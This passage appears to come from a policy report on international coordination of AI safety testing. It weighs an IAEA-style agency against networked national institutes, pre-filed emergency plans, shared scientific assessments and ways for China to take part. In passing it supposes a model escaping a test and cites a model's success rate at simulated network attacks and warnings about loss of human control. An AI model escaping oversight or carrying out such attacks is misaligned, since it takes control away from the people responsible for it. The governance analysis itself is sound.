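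Chatham House would like Britain to coordinate the middle powers as well. This would mainly require officials' time and political attention from the British government. Britain would also need to invite Singapore, which is not a G20 member but has led more joint testing than any G20 country except Britain. Canada is another possible organiser. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called in a speech at Chatham House for coalitions of like-minded countries, and Canada signed both the Call for Control and the Paris call.

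### A new institution or connected national bodies

Støre compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites in countries that have agreed to its inspections. A similar body for AI could send its own experts to a developer, so no country would have to trust another country's institute.

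In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports the Call's demands for testing and standards but doubts that a new institution is the answer. He thinks governments rely too heavily on companies for the evidence needed to regulate them, and should first build their own expertise.

He takes his model from the internet, which no single body runs. One organisation develops technical standards, others allocate addresses in their regions, and another coordinates domain names. Internet security developed similarly. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, specialists set up an emergency response centre. Countries and companies created their own response teams rather than treating the centre as a world authority, and in 1990 they began to connect these teams through a forum called FIRST.

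Komaitis wants the institutes to develop along the same lines. Each would know how people use AI in its own country, and all would follow common standards so that someone in Nairobi could repeat a test from London. An accreditation system would show which institutes could safely handle frontier models. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Wyckoff (2025) had made the related argument at Brookings that only networks can keep up with the pace of AI.

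The comparison with the internet is weak on access. Response teams usually defended networks that their own employers ran, so they could examine a fault without asking permission, whereas the UK institute tests models that belong to foreign companies. Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and calls for controlled access to models, but connecting the institutes would not by itself persuade the White House to allow that access.

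An international institution would have the same problem. The IAEA can inspect only what governments let it inspect, and an AI agency without American and Chinese consent could examine few of the most capable models. Uranium is also easier to measure than the abilities of a model. If governments had agreed to meet whenever a model could complete a simulated network attack in at least half of its attempts, Mythos Preview's three successes in ten would have left them unsure whether to meet. Its true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 11% to 60%.

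An international institution would therefore need the common methods that the national bodies are still working out, and probably their staff as well. This supports Komaitis's case for starting with national institutes, which governments can expand and connect now, each at its own expense, while a treaty could take years. His plan is weaker on verification. If the US centre reported that an American model was safe, a Chinese official would have little reason to believe it, however good the method. Only inspectors whom both governments accepted could solve this problem.

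Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests that a public authority describe possible emergencies and that AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans in advance for how they would respond. A developer might state that if its model escaped a test, it would shut the model down within an hour and alert certain agencies. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps or conflicts. Only the participants would see the sensitive parts.

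If the United States had filed a plan of this kind before June 2026, it might have specified whether allied testers would keep their access during an export ban. But companies and governments like to keep their options open, and writing detailed plans takes skilled staff. Mengesha proposes rewards for good plans, such as access to public computing power, and deposits that companies would lose if they failed to act as promised. No authority could easily impose a deposit on the White House, but Mengesha argues that openness about plans may improve coordination even without a legal commitment.

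### Whether shared science can produce agreement

Scientists can agree on evidence without a treaty. Governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which reviews research on the risks of general-purpose AI. The Singapore Consensus of 2025 set out research priorities that scientists from several countries, including the United States and China, could support. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence published a brief on the loss of human control the same day as the Call for Control, and Guterres encouraged developers and AI safety institutes to contribute their expertise, WAM reported.

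Mengesha describes experiments in which players had to pool money to avoid a disaster. When they did not know how much was needed or how bad the disaster would be, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. This suggests that if scientists could narrow the range of opinion about when AI becomes dangerous, governments might be readier to accept burdensome limits without anyone forcing them.

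The range is still wide. When the UK institute warned in November 2026 that AI could outgrow human control, it said this was highly uncertain. A report that is honest about such uncertainty might leave governments as divided as before. Governments also disagree about more than facts. Burnham and Trump could read the same assessment and still differ over whether to slow down an American company, because they answer to different voters and stand to lose different things.

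Shared assessments take fewer resources than testing, but their writers can only review the evidence they are allowed to see. Developers' contracts keep many results private, and the US centre no longer publishes its assessments of particular models. Institutes could improve the shared assessments by giving the writers confidential briefings or summaries that developers have approved. Adan, Guest and Araujo thought the Network and the UN would both benefit, because the Network would supply technical knowledge and the UN would supply the legitimacy that a group of ten lacks.

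Joint scientific work has already produced agreement on methods, as the Network's guidance shows, but it is much less likely to settle who may test a model or when a company must stop.

### How China could take part

China develops some of the most capable models outside the United States but has no seat in the Network. Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed either making China an associate member without a vote or letting particular Chinese institutions join as observers. They suggested the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a policy institute at Tsinghua University. The laboratory has built a platform for evaluating models and a test of whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. A third candidate, a research academy under the industry ministry, is closer to the government and runs its own evaluations. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded later, includes all three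 and could act as a single contact.

The British government set a precedent at Bletchley Park by inviting Chinese officials to some meetings and not to others. The Network could likewise invite them to join some short projects and not others. If cooperation went badly, it would end when the project did.

American officials would probably object that techniques for bringing out a model's hidden abilities could help Chinese developers or the Chinese armed forces. The members could respond by limiting a first project to models that anyone can download and methods they have already published, though the US government might still refuse. The project would give the members a second opinion on their guidance from people who test a different set of models.

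The American and Chinese governments could also talk directly. On 20 September 2026, four days before a planned meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping, senior officials from both countries pledged further discussions on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Such talks can reach the people who control export rules and security policy, which the institutes cannot do. But they exclude other countries. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a private warning system, Japan or Kenya might learn of a dangerous incident only afterwards.

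Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only in a crisis. If so, the most useful preparation would be modest. American and Chinese experts could agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, and each government could name an office for the other to contact when one occurs. Neither step would require a government to reveal a model or accept an inspector.
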